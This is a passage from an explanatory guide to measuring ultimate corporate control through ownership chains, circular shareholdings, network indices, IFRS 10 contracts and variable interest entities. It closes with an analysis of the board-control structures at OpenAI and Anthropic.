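Edwards and Weichenrieder then separated companies with direct owners from those with owners further up a chain. The expected pattern appeared in the first group, where the weakest-link figure is simply the owner's votes, but not in the second. The weakest-link rule therefore performed badly for the companies where researchers need it. Overall, measures that traced chains did no better than those that used only direct shareholdings, so Edwards and Weichenrieder doubted that pyramids were a major source of the wedge in Germany.

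Three years of data from one country can't settle the matter. Most owners' stakes changed little over that time, leaving little variation to study. To be sure of their ownership data, Edwards and Weichenrieder left out companies whose chains led to unlisted firms with unknown owners. As a result, their sample has unusually few pyramids and its companies are larger than average. German employees also elect between a third and half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, so a German shareholder's votes may give less control than the same votes elsewhere. In East Asia, Claessens and colleagues did find the expected discount using the weakest-link rule.

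Share prices are also limited evidence about control, because they reflect what investors expect a controller to take. A measure could predict that badly and still correctly identify who would win a vote. The German results are a good reason to recalculate a weakest-link wedge by another method before relying on it, but not to stop tracing chains. The example of the owners with 26 and 90 per cent is a stronger objection to the rule, because it doesn't depend on data from any country.

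### Comparing the 20 per cent cut-off with an index

A researcher who only wants to know whether a company has a controller may not need an index. Aminadav and Papaioannou classified their listed companies from 2012 both by the 20 per cent cut-off and by the Shapley-Shubik index, under which a controller needed more than 75 per cent of the power.

The two methods agreed on 90.4 per cent of the companies. Many of these must have been easy cases, such as companies with a majority owner. In 636 companies, about 2.4 per cent, someone passed the 20 per cent cut-off but other large shareholders kept their power below 75 per cent. In another 7.2 per cent, nobody had more than 20 per cent of the votes but the index still identified a controller. Using the index raised the share of companies with a controller from 46.3 to 51.1 per cent.

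A large stake may not give a shareholder control of a company if others also have large stakes. The four main shareholders of the Russian gas producer Novatek had about 28, 23, 16 and 9 per cent, so none could control it alone. But Gerald Schwartz controlled the Canadian investment firm Onex with about 13 per cent because the other holdings were much smaller.

The formula x ÷ (1 − x) would give Schwartz a power of only about 15 per cent, and the holder of a 20 per cent stake a power of 25 per cent. Aminadav and Papaioannou's index identifies controllers with stakes below 20 per cent, so it must treat small investors differently, perhaps by leaving out many who don't vote. Two studies can therefore both use "the Shapley-Shubik index" and reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

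The choice between the cut-off and the index hardly matters for broad comparisons. Before adjusting for other differences, companies in countries with French-style civil law were more likely to have a controller than those in common-law countries, by 34 percentage points with the cut-off and 28 with the index. But a 90 per cent rate of agreement should give little reassurance to someone investigating a company with four large shareholders, because the methods are most likely to differ on companies of that kind.

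### When to report one figure and when to report a range

If someone holds a majority at every link, the investigator can name that person and give the stakes. There is no need to report a range, because the other shareholders can't outvote the majority holder on ordinary decisions, even if they all vote together. One answer is also enough when a law prescribes the test. For example, Operator's bank has to apply the legal definition of a beneficial owner, even if an index gives a different result.

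Once a link falls below half, the result depends on who turns up to vote. In an earlier study, Edwards and Weichenrieder measured control by each owner's share of the votes actually cast at the annual meeting. The same idea works with the Shapley-Shubik index. If the same proportion of shares votes at both Middle and Operator, and the large shareholders always vote, Ana's multiplied power changes as follows:

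| Shares voting | Holding's power at Middle | Middle's power at Operator | Ana's power at Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here the investigator should name Ana as the controller, because nobody else is a plausible one, but report her power as a range to show how secure her position is. Attendance figures from past meetings would narrow the range. The investigator should also list the three stakes beside it so that readers can apply a different rule.

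When a company has several large shareholders, the investigator may not be able to name a single controller. Suppose two others hold 25 and 20 per cent of Operator, and small investors hold the remaining 25. If everyone votes and the large shareholders act independently, Middle has 34 per cent of the power and the other two have 30 per cent each. If those two always vote together, Middle's power falls to 4 per cent, because it needs the support of four-fifths of the small investors to win. Ana's multiplied power falls from 22.6 to 2.7 per cent. The investigator should report both results, state the assumption behind each, and look for a voting agreement between the other two shareholders.

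## Resolving circular shareholdings and very large networks

A company's large shareholders may include another company further down its own ownership chain. Following the votes upwards then leads in a circle, as with Allianz and Munich Reinsurance.

Suppose company P owns 50 per cent of company A, A owns 40 per cent of company B, and B owns 30 per cent of A. Small investors own the rest of A and B. An investigator who starts at B finds A, and behind A she finds P and B. Nobody owns P, so that branch ends. The other branch goes from B to A and back to B without end.

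She can escape the loop by listing the companies she has visited and stopping when one comes up again. That is enough to find P, but not to work out P's share of the profits, because money can go round the loop more than once.

### Adding up every lap

Say A earns $1 million, and both companies pay out everything they receive. P gets $500,000, B gets $300,000 and A's small investors get $200,000. B pays out its $300,000, and 40 per cent of that, or $120,000, goes back to A. A pays this out as well, so P gets another $60,000. Each lap returns 12 per cent (0.4 × 0.3) of the money from the lap before, so P's share of A's profits is

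0.5 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …) = 0.5 ÷ 0.88 = 56.8 per cent.

P's share of B's profits is 40 per cent of that, or 22.7 per cent. If the investigator had stopped after one lap, she would have reported 50 and 20 per cent.

For a larger group she needs a matrix, a grid of numbers that she can multiply as a whole. Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo set out the method for business groups in 1989, and Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, restate it. The grid, W, has a row for each owner and a column for each company, and each box contains the fraction of the company that the owner holds directly. Multiplying W by itself gives W², which contains the stakes that run through one intermediate company. W³ contains those that run through two, and so on. The sum is

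W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1, and the raised −1 means an inverse, which does the job of division. The formula is the grid version of dividing by 1 − 0.12, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. The result is called *integrated ownership*. For the loop between A and B, it gives the outside owners these shares, in per cent:

| Owner | Direct share of A | Direct share of B | Total share of A | Total share of B |
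|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0 | 56.8 | 22.7 |
| A's small investors | 20 | 0 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| B's small investors | 0 | 60 | 20.5 | 68.2 |

These add up to 100 per cent of each company's profits. But the formula also produces rows for A and B, which assign 34.1 per cent of A's profits to B and 13.6 per cent to A itself, although both companies only pass that money on. With these rows included, the column for A adds up to nearly 148 per cent.

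*Controlling firms through the Majority Voting Rule* (Chapelle and Szafarz, 2005) removes this double counting by multiplying each company's row by the fraction of its shares held outside the grid. This helps when the small investors have no rows of their own. A's small investors own 20 per cent of it, so A's 45.5 per cent of B shrinks to 9.1 per cent, the share of B those investors are entitled to.

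### Votes in a loop

Voting power does not shrink each time around the loop, as the share of profits does. P holds half of A's votes, so A's other shareholders can tie with P but can't outvote it. If P chooses A's board, it controls the 40 per cent of B's votes that A holds. If those are enough to choose B's board, P also controls the 30 per cent of A's votes that B holds. P then directs 80 per cent of A's votes while its share of A's profits is 56.8 per cent. But if B's small investors elect a hostile board, B could vote with A's small investors and deadlock P.

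Larger cross-holdings can leave outside owners with no control at all. Suppose A and B each own 60 per cent of the other, and outsiders own the remaining 40 per cent of each. A's outsiders are entitled to 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 62.5 per cent, of A's profits, and B's outsiders are entitled to the other 37.5 per cent. These percentages are reversed for B's profits. Together, the outsiders are entitled to all the profits of both companies, even though they own only a minority of the shares in each.

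Yet they can never win a vote, because B's directors cast 60 per cent of the votes at A and A's directors cast 60 per cent at B. The two boards can keep re-electing each other, so the managers control both companies without owning a share in either. The managers have to stay on good terms, since each board could dismiss the other, but that is easy if the same people sit on both.

### Companies that own themselves

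The economist Katsuhito Iwai argued in *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999) that companies can own themselves through circular shareholdings. A company is both a legal person and a thing that shareholders own, so one that held a majority of its own shares would be its own controlling owner. The law generally stops a company from voting its own shares, but two companies can get much the same result by holding each other's shares. The individual stakes can be small if enough companies take part. For example, if twelve companies each own 5 per cent of each of the others, the group holds 55 per cent of every member.

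This describes voting power accurately but is less accurate about the profits, because outsiders keep their claim on them. However, outsiders receive dividends only if directors they can't remove declare them.

Several countries restrict these loops. Britain's Companies Act 2006 bars a subsidiary from being a member (a registered shareholder) of its own holding company, so two companies can't lawfully hold 60 per cent of each other. Under the Delaware Code, if one company holds a majority of the votes in another, the second cannot vote any shares it owns in the first. In the 60 per cent loop, neither company could vote its block, and the outsiders would choose both boards. Japan's Companies Act has a similar rule that starts at a quarter of the votes. None of these rules applies to the ring of twelve, because no company in it holds more than 5 per cent of another.

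The choice of threshold could determine who controls Operator. Suppose Operator bought 45 per cent of Middle from the small investors, leaving them with 15 per cent and Holding with its existing 40. Ana's stakes of 60, 40 and 30 per cent would be unchanged, but her share of Operator's profits would rise from 7.2 to 8.3 per cent. At a 20 per cent threshold, she would still be Operator's controller under the weakest-link and last-link rules, because hers is the only chain at that threshold that doesn't loop back to Operator.

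She would probably have lost control, though. Operator would need the support of only about a third of Middle's remaining small investors to choose Middle's board, while Holding would need about two-thirds. Middle's board casts the largest block of votes at Operator. Holding's power at Middle, measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, would fall from 66.7 to 11.1 per cent, while Operator's would be 44.4 per cent. Whoever makes Operator's investment decisions, human or AI, could in effect buy a say in choosing its supervisors.

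Delaware's rule would not prevent this, because Middle's 30 per cent of Operator is not a majority. Under Japan's rule, Operator could not vote its shares in Middle. Holding would then have 40 of the 55 per cent of Middle's shares that could still be voted, and Ana's control would be more secure than before.

### Applying the majority rule first

The matrix formula measures claims on profit, so using it to identify a controller can give the wrong answer even when there is no loop. In an example from Chapelle and Szafarz, firm 1 owns 40 per cent of firm 3 and 40 per cent of firm 4. Firm 2 owns 60 per cent of firm 3 and 9 per cent of firm 4, and firm 3 owns 51 per cent of firm 4. Firm 1's direct and indirect stakes in firm 4 add up to 60.4 per cent, which looks like a majority. But firm 2 controls firm 4, because it has a majority of the votes in firm 3, which has a majority of the votes in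 firm 4.

Chapelle and Szafarz therefore apply the majority rule before adding anything up. They raise any stake that carries more than half of a company's votes to 100 per cent and set the other owners' stakes in that company to zero. Where nobody has a majority, they leave the stakes alone. Then they add up the chains, remove the double counting and divide the result by the owner's share of the profits to get what they call a *control ratio*.

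They tried the method on the business group of the Belgian investor Albert Frère as it stood in December 2003, with 22 shareholdings on up to seven levels. The family had full control of the holding company CNP and 40.4 per cent of its profits, a control-to-profit ratio of 2.5. At the oil company TotalFinaElf the ratio was 14.9, but the family had only 3.3 per cent of the control and 0.2 per cent of the profits. A high ratio means that an owner's share of control is much larger than its share of profits, though both may be small.

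Frère's side and the Canadian Desmarais family each owned half of Parjointco, a company in the group. If the threshold had been 49.9 per cent, both would have had full control of it. Chapelle and Szafarz use this kind of contradiction to argue for a majority threshold. Their argument is sound for control that nobody can challenge, but the method gives low figures when the other owners are scattered. For Ana, it gives 100 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent of Operator, while the weakest-link rule gives 30 per cent.

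In the loop between P, A and B, a single share can change P's control figures. P owns exactly half of A, which is not a majority, so its control figures equal its shares of the profits, 56.8 per cent for A and 22.7 per cent for B. If P buys one more share of A, it has 100 per cent of the control of A and 40 per cent of B. The calculation then treats B's stake in A as zero, which removes the loop.

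The method fails on the 60 per cent loop. Both stakes become 100 per cent, so each lap around the loop adds as much as the last, and I − W has no inverse. The resulting error is useful because it points to a group of companies that controls itself.

A small loop can also hide which company is at the top of a group. If a subsidiary buys 1 per cent of its ultimate parent, the parent strictly speaking has an owner and is no longer at the top. Chapelle and Szafarz suggest ignoring such holdings up to a limit that the investigator chooses and reports.

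### The 737 most powerful shareholders

Vitali and colleagues wanted to know who controlled the world's transnational corporations. They took 43,060 of them from the 2007 edition of Orbis and followed the ownership links in both directions, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders. They measured each holder's *network control*, the total revenue that it can influence directly or through other companies:

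control of i = the sum, over every company j, of i's control of j × (j's revenue + j's own network control).

Loops inflate this figure. Suppose A and B each have revenue of $1 million, and control is proportional to shares. The formula gives A control over $591,000, made up of $455,000 of B's revenue and $136,000 of A's own revenue counted through the loop. Vitali and colleagues correct this by deleting every link into a company before calculating that company's control, which reduces A's figure to $400,000. In their example of six firms with a total value of 6, the correction reduced one firm's calculated control from 54 to 3.7.

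Vitali and colleagues also correct the figures for owners outside the loop. If companies own nearly all of one another's shares, the uncorrected formula assigns the value of the entire group to whoever holds the few remaining shares. This is right for profits, which circulate within the loop until they reach an outside owner, but it greatly overstates that owner's control. They therefore credit the outside owner only with its direct stake in the loop's corrected value. For P this means 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. The correction is therefore unsuitable for calculating dividends.

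"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 holders had 80 per cent of the control over the revenue of transnational corporations. Loops of ownership linked a core of 1,318 companies, and 147 corporations in it held nearly 40 per cent of the control. Three-quarters of the core were financial firms. Two other ways of converting shares into control gave similar totals of 763 and 648 holders.

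Vitali and colleagues say that no study had shown the core acting as a bloc, although they call its top holders an economic "super-entity", which suggests that they act together. A link in the network means only that one company holds shares in another. The ranking also has some odd entries, such as the Depository Trust Company at number 39, which holds shares on behalf of banks and brokers and would not normally decide how to vote them.

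Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, make two further objections to network control. Suppose C owns 30 per cent of A directly and a majority of D, which owns another 25 per cent of A. C directs 55 per cent of A's votes, but by their reading network control assigns C no control of A, because neither block is a majority by itself. If D instead owned a majority of A, network control would count both C and D as having full control of A.

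When Mizuno and colleagues calculated network control for ultimate owners in 2016, the asset manager BlackRock ranked 882nd, and governments and oil companies filled many of the top places. Different data must explain part of the difference from the earlier ranking. The two teams also seem to treat minority stakes differently when nobody has a majority. Mizuno and colleagues count them as zero, while an example in the earlier study counts them at their actual percentage. The figure of 737 is good evidence that large shareholdings were concentrated in 2007, but it doesn't establish that 737 people or firms ran the world's largest companies.

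### Finding parents among 4.2 million British companies

Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, had a more practical aim, which was to find the owner at the top of each company in Britain's register of people with significant control. Their method, α-ICON, uses the same sum over all chains but gives longer chains less weight:

W + αW² + α²W³ + … = W(I − αW)⁻¹.

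The damping factor α lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only direct holdings count, and close to 1, all chains count almost equally. Polovnikov and colleagues mainly used 0.999, which barely reduces the weight of long chains but keeps the sum finite.

It would not always settle otherwise, because the register omits small holders and gives stakes in bands. Polovnikov and colleagues therefore scale the recorded stakes in each company to add up to 100 per cent. If A and B were British, the register would omit their small investors, and P would be the only recorded owner outside the loop. The method would then give P almost 100 per cent of both companies instead of 56.8 and 22.7 per cent. In the 60 per cent loop, each company would appear to own all of the other, and with α at 0.999 each would have a stake of about 50,000 per cent in the other. Such figures can only be used for ranking.

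To save computing time, Polovnikov and colleagues repeatedly remove holders that nobody owns and companies that own nothing, until only loops and the companies connecting them remain. Out of 4.2 million companies, this left 517, mostly pairs that owned each other. They were surprised to find any loops, given the British ban. But the ban covers only subsidiaries, so two companies that each held 30 per cent of the other could lawfully appear in the register.

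They tested the method against lists of subsidiaries that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each British subsidiary, α-ICON ranked the possible owners, where possible considering only those that had no owner themselves. It ranked the true parent first for 96.1 per cent of 1,007 subsidiaries. Looking only at direct holdings identified the true parent for 38.4 per cent.

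The 1,007 exclude 355 links between parent and subsidiary that Polovnikov and colleagues could not trace in the register at all. If those count as failures, the success rate is about 71 per cent. The missing records are not the algorithm's fault, but an investigator would face the same gaps. The test also provides little evidence about loops, which are very rare in the register, or about companies whose control is in dispute. The parents in the test are companies with securities traded in the United States, so finding one does not identify a human being.

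α-ICON also measures stakes more than control. The food company Boparan Holdings has two ultimate owners, one with between 50 and 75 per cent and the other with between 25 and 50. The smaller owner can't win a vote against the larger, but α-ICON still gives that owner about a quarter of the pair's total control over the group's companies. Polovnikov and colleagues point out that a user could add a threshold by setting smaller stakes to zero.

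### Simulating who wins

The *Network Power Index* of Mizuno and colleagues uses simulation to extend the Shapley-Shubik index to whole networks. In each round, the simulation puts every company's shareholders in a random order. The shareholder whose votes complete a majority gains control of the company, which then takes that shareholder's label. In later rounds, shareholders with the same label vote together. An owner's index for a company is the fraction of rounds in which the company carries that owner's label.

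In one of their examples, B owns 40 per cent of A, while C and D own 30 per cent each. C also owns half of D. When C wins D, which happens half the time, it has 60 per cent of A and so wins A too. Otherwise it wins A a third of the time. C's index for A is ½ + ½ × ⅓, or two-thirds, while B, the largest direct shareholder, has a sixth.

A loop can trap the simulation, because a label may keep circulating and make one shareholder look like the owner of the whole group. Mizuno and colleagues deal with this by occasionally giving a company back its original label at random. In the 60 per cent loop, A and B should each come out as the controller about half the time, and the outsiders never. This correctly shows that the outsiders have no power, but the split between A and B does not represent a real contest for control.

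The index ranked the Chinese government first when applied to 49 million companies in 2016. BlackRock, which came first when only direct holdings counted, fell to 31,340th. This is because the index passes BlackRock's power up to its own shareholders, the largest of which had 21 per cent. But BlackRock's managers decide how to cast many of the votes attached to its holdings, so the index leaves out something important by giving them almost no power.

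Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023) responded in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* with *Network Power Flow*, which measures how much control passes down through each shareholder. They use the same simulated winners, then add up the revenue of the companies below each shareholder, multiplying each company's revenue by 0.85 for every step down. In December 2020 data, BlackRock had a flow of $7.87 trillion but an index close to zero.

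Loops make the flow too large, because the calculation counts the same companies again on each lap. The French banking group BPCE and its subsidiaries owned shares in one another, and BPCE had a flow of $2.5 trillion but an index of only $0.39 trillion. Mizuno and colleagues suggest using such gaps to detect loops. This works best for shareholders at the top of a chain, since an intermediary such as BlackRock has a large gap even without a loop. The damping makes ordinary figures too small, so Mizuno and colleagues divide everything by 0.59 to bring the two measures into line.

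Research from 2026 has mainly organised and applied these measures. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) sort the field into six families and assess how well each identifies ultimate controllers and captures the power of intermediaries. They find hybrids that combine voting games with network flows the most promising. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) applies both of the measures by Mizuno and colleagues to foreign direct investment, and warns that they give a global picture without showing who controls a particular firm. This limitation applies to the totals and the flow measure, but the simulation produces an index for each owner in each company.

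### Choosing a method

The table applies each method to the loop in which P owns exactly half of A:

| Task | Method | P's figures for A and B | Error that a loop can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up profits | Matrix sum | 56.8% and 22.7% | Totals above 100% if companies in the loop count as final owners |
| Finding control that nobody can outvote | Chapelle and Szafarz | 56.8% and 22.7%, or 100% and 40% with one more share | No answer for a group that controls itself |
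| Measuring concentration across an economy | Vitali and colleagues, with control proportional to shares | 50% and 20% | The same revenue counted on every lap, unless corrected |
| Finding a distant parent in a large register | α-ICON, on British register data | Almost 100% of both | Inflated stakes when small investors are missing |
| Estimating who would win votes | Network Power Index | About 100% and 67% | One member of the loop wrongly named as owner of all |
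| Measuring the role of intermediaries | Network Power Flow | None for a single company | Control counted repeatedly |

For a single firm such as Operator, an investigator is better off drawing the loop on paper, using the matrix sum for the profits, and then asking who decides how to vote each block of shares. The methods for large networks are more useful for choosing which of several million companies to investigate.

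Some loops don't appear in shareholdings. Several of Vanguard's own funds own the asset manager Vanguard, and investors own the funds, so the shareholdings form no loop. But Vanguard also runs the funds that own it, which closes the loop through a management role that a share register doesn't record. Mizuno and colleagues conclude that Vanguard is independent of any outside corporate influence.

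## Finding control that does not come from shares

A management role like Vanguard's is one of several arrangements that can give control without shares. An investigator who has finished with the share registers should read the company's charter and main contracts, looking for the following:

| Arrangement | What it allows | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Right to appoint directors | Choosing the board without winning an election | Charter, terms of special shares |
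| Shareholder agreement | Directing other holders' votes, or hiring and dismissing managers | The agreement, company announcements |
| Veto or golden share | Blocking listed decisions, such as a sale | Charter |
| Management contract | Running the business from day to day | The contract, annual report |
| Loan covenant | Restricting the borrower, and pressing it harder after a breach | Loan agreement, notes to the accounts |
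| Dependence on one supplier or licence | Threatening to withhold something the company can't replace | Supply and licence contracts |
| Nominee | Voting shares registered in another person's name | Loans, powers of attorney, family ties |

A shareholder agreement can give an investor power over a company without a majority of the votes. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) includes an example in which one investor has 40 per cent of a company's votes and twelve others have 5 per cent each. The twelve could together outvote the largest investor, but an agreement lets that investor appoint, dismiss and pay the managers. Changing the agreement takes a two-thirds majority, which the twelve don't have. The largest investor therefore has power over the company, even if it has never dismissed anyone.

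A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not make one. A government that privatises a company may keep a *golden share*, a single share with a right to block actions such as a foreign takeover. The government couldn't use that share to set the company's prices.

A loan covenant is a borrower's promise to the lender, such as not to borrow more elsewhere. It normally gives the lender little say in the business. But after a breach, the lender may be able to demand its money back at once, and directors who can't repay will probably do what it asks. The committee that interprets IFRS 10 concluded in 2013 that when a breach allows a lender to use new rights, accountants must reconsider who controls the company.

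Nominees are harder to find because the paperwork may be private. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) reproduces the full guidance to IFRS 10, which lists signs that one shareholder may be acting for another. If Ana lent a friend the money for his shares, or if he needs her permission to sell them, an investigator should ask whether he also votes as she wishes.

### The accounting test for control

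Companies in many countries use IFRS 10 to decide whether to combine another company's accounts with their own. It is useful for tracing because it covers contracts as well as votes, and because a parent company's published accounts show which companies it believes it controls. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it has all of the following:

1. power over the company's *relevant activities*, meaning those that significantly affect its returns;
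2. exposure to variable returns, meaning gains or losses that depend on how the company performs;
3. the ability to use that power to affect its own returns.

The investigator first identifies the activities that matter most, such as buying and selling, developing products or raising money, and then asks who has the right to direct them. If two investors direct different activities, the one directing the activities that most affect returns has power. If neither can act without the other, neither controls the company alone.

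A right counts only if its holder could use it in practice. The holder may be unable to use it because they can't get the information they need or no other manager could take over the work. Rights that only protect an investor, such as a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment, do not give the investor power over the company.

Variable returns include dividends, fees, and savings an investor makes by combining the company's operations with its own. Even fixed interest on a bond counts as variable under the standard, because the borrower might default.

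IFRS 10 sets no fixed percentage at which a shareholder with less than half the votes has power over a company. In one example, an investor with 48 per cent has power because thousands of unconnected shareholders hold the rest and none has more than 1 per cent. In another, an investor has 35 per cent, three others have 5 per cent each, and small investors hold the rest. Shareholders with 75 per cent of the votes voted at recent meetings, so the investor had less than half of the votes cast. It doesn't have power, even if enough of the others have so far happened to vote the same way.

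Suppose turnout is also 75 per cent at Middle and Operator. Holding's 40 per cent would be 53 per cent of the votes cast at Middle, so Holding would probably include Middle in its accounts. Middle's 30 per cent would be only 40 per cent of the votes cast at Operator, so Middle probably wouldn't include Operator. That could change if turnout at Operator regularly fell below 60 per cent, because Middle would then have most of the votes cast. If the evidence is unclear, the standard treats the investor as not having control.

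### Telling a principal from an agent

A person or company that makes all of another company's important decisions may be acting for somebody else. IFRS 10 calls the decision-maker an *agent* if it acts mainly for the benefit of others, and a *principal* if it acts mainly for itself. An agent does not control the company, and its decision-making rights count as belonging to whoever it acts for.

If one party has the right to dismiss the decision-maker without giving a reason, and could use that right in practice, the decision-maker is an agent. Otherwise, the accountant weighs how much freedom the decision-maker has, what rights others have, how the decision-maker is paid, and how much it stands to gain or lose. A decision-maker whose pay is out of line with the service or with normal market terms can't be an agent.

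The IFRS Foundation illustrates this with investment managers, all of whom receive ordinary market fees:

| Manager's investment | Who can dismiss the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a fund with narrow investment rules | Nobody, though investors can withdraw money within limits | Agent |
| 2% of a fund with wide discretion | A majority of investors, but only for breach of contract | Agent |
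| 20% of a similar fund | A majority of investors, but only for breach of contract | Possibly a principal |
| 20% of a similar fund | An independent board that reappoints the manager each year | Agent |
| 35% of the shares in a vehicle financed mostly by debt | A majority of many scattered investors, for any reason | Principal |

The two managers with 20 per cent have the same incentives, but only one answers to a board that can replace it and has other firms to choose from. In the last case, the investors have a broader right to dismiss the manager, but there are so many of them that they would struggle to use it. The manager's shares also take the first losses, so it has a large stake in the results.

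### Controlling a company without owning any of it

China restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. Many Chinese companies that raise money abroad get round this with a *variable interest entity*, a company they control through contracts. Suppose foreign investors buy shares in a company, Offshore, which owns a subsidiary in China. A separate Chinese company, Licensee, has the licence that a foreign-owned company can't hold. Its founder, Chen, owns all its shares.

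Chen signs contracts that let Offshore's subsidiary vote his shares, buy them whenever the law allows, and seize them if he breaks the agreement. Licensee also agrees to pay the subsidiary 95 per cent of its profit as a fee.

The subsidiary has power because it can use Chen's votes to choose Licensee's board. Its returns vary, since it receives $9.5 million if Licensee makes $10 million and $3.8 million if Licensee makes $4 million. It uses the power for its own benefit and nobody at Licensee can dismiss it, so it is a principal. Offshore would therefore include Licensee in its accounts without owning any of Licensee's shares. Licensee's register would show Chen as the owner of 100 per cent, although he has signed away the votes and all but 5 per cent of the profits.

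This kind of control is weaker than a majority shareholding. If Chen refused to cooperate, the subsidiary would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce contracts designed to get round a Chinese restriction. If the court refused, the subsidiary's rights would be worth little, and Chen would control Licensee after all.

A contract can also give someone power that goes unused for years. In an example from IFRS 10, a company only collects debts and passes on the money, and an investor has agreed to take over any debt that goes unpaid. That investor has power over the company, because dealing with defaults is the only activity that significantly affects returns. Whoever handles the unusual cases at an AI-run firm does not necessarily control it in the same way. The debt company's routine work leaves almost nothing to decide, but Operator's systems might choose what to buy and at what price, and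 those decisions could affect its profits every day.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26 per cent of the equity, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

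The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, even though Microsoft holds a larger stake. An investigator who treated those stakes as votes and chose the largest would wrongly name Microsoft as the controller. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation holds them. Selling new shares to investors would not reduce this power, because it doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26 per cent stake. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's approval for any sale of most of the business, any change to the mission and, with some exceptions, any new shares that carry a vote for directors.

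Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general secured a similar commitment, with "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. The difference matters because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the reorganisation.

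If each share carried an equal vote on removing directors, the Foundation's 26 per cent would not have been enough to block a two-thirds vote for removal in October 2025. But its opponents would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, and could not have succeeded without Microsoft. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. The shareholders' power therefore looks more like a way to put pressure on directors than a way to take over the board.

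The Foundation's safety committee can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. Not For Private Gain points out that the agreement doesn't fully define the committee's powers and that some of the detail appears to be in an unpublished document from September 2024.

Whether the Foundation would use its powers against the company's wishes is untested. When OpenAI announced the structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI promised that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year. The OpenAI Foundation later announced that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Directors who sit on both boards would have to judge, for the Foundation, decisions they had made at the company.

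One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A right can exist even if nobody has used it, so this doesn't settle who has control. The nonprofit's board also tried to use its control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) recounts that more than 700 employees revolted and Microsoft threatened to hire them. Altman got his job back, and the board's membership changed. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep the company together without him.

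The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth, because it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The concern seems reasonable, though a foundation with no stake in the company would have less money for its charitable work.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

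Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, to sell shares to the public. The company's structure divides control between two bodies, each holding one special share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven co-founders who remains involved has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors will buy Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 per cent.

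Neither special share carries any claim on profits, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The founders have a financial stake through their own Class A shares, but the trustees are supposed to have none. Their cash-flow rights therefore can't be used to predict what they will do, as with the trustee and salaried director discussed earlier.

A 50 per cent voting threshold would identify Founder LLC as the controller, while a test based on who appoints most of the board would identify the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list, uses the second approach. Under its rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance requirements. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations.

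The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to rely on the directors it had chosen, or replace them with others willing to act. The founders use their votes to choose who fills the remaining seats.

The trust's power also depends on who can take it away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, conference slides from July 2026, describes a rule that let a large enough majority of stockholders restructure or dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent. The slides predate the filing, so an investigator should check the current charter and trust agreement. If either account is right, the trust can choose most of the board only while the people with power over it allow it to.

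Nobody has yet seen what happens when the trust and the founders disagree, and the slides describe the trust as never having been stress-tested. Anthropic told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The arrangement will also change once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports. An investigator should therefore record the charter's date as well as its terms.

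### Who votes the shares in a fund?

Asset managers invest money for savers and pension schemes, usually through funds. A fund owns the shares, but its manager normally decides how to vote them. Some large clients keep that decision for themselves or give the manager instructions. Many managers pay *proxy advisers*, firms that study the proposals at company meetings and recommend how to vote.

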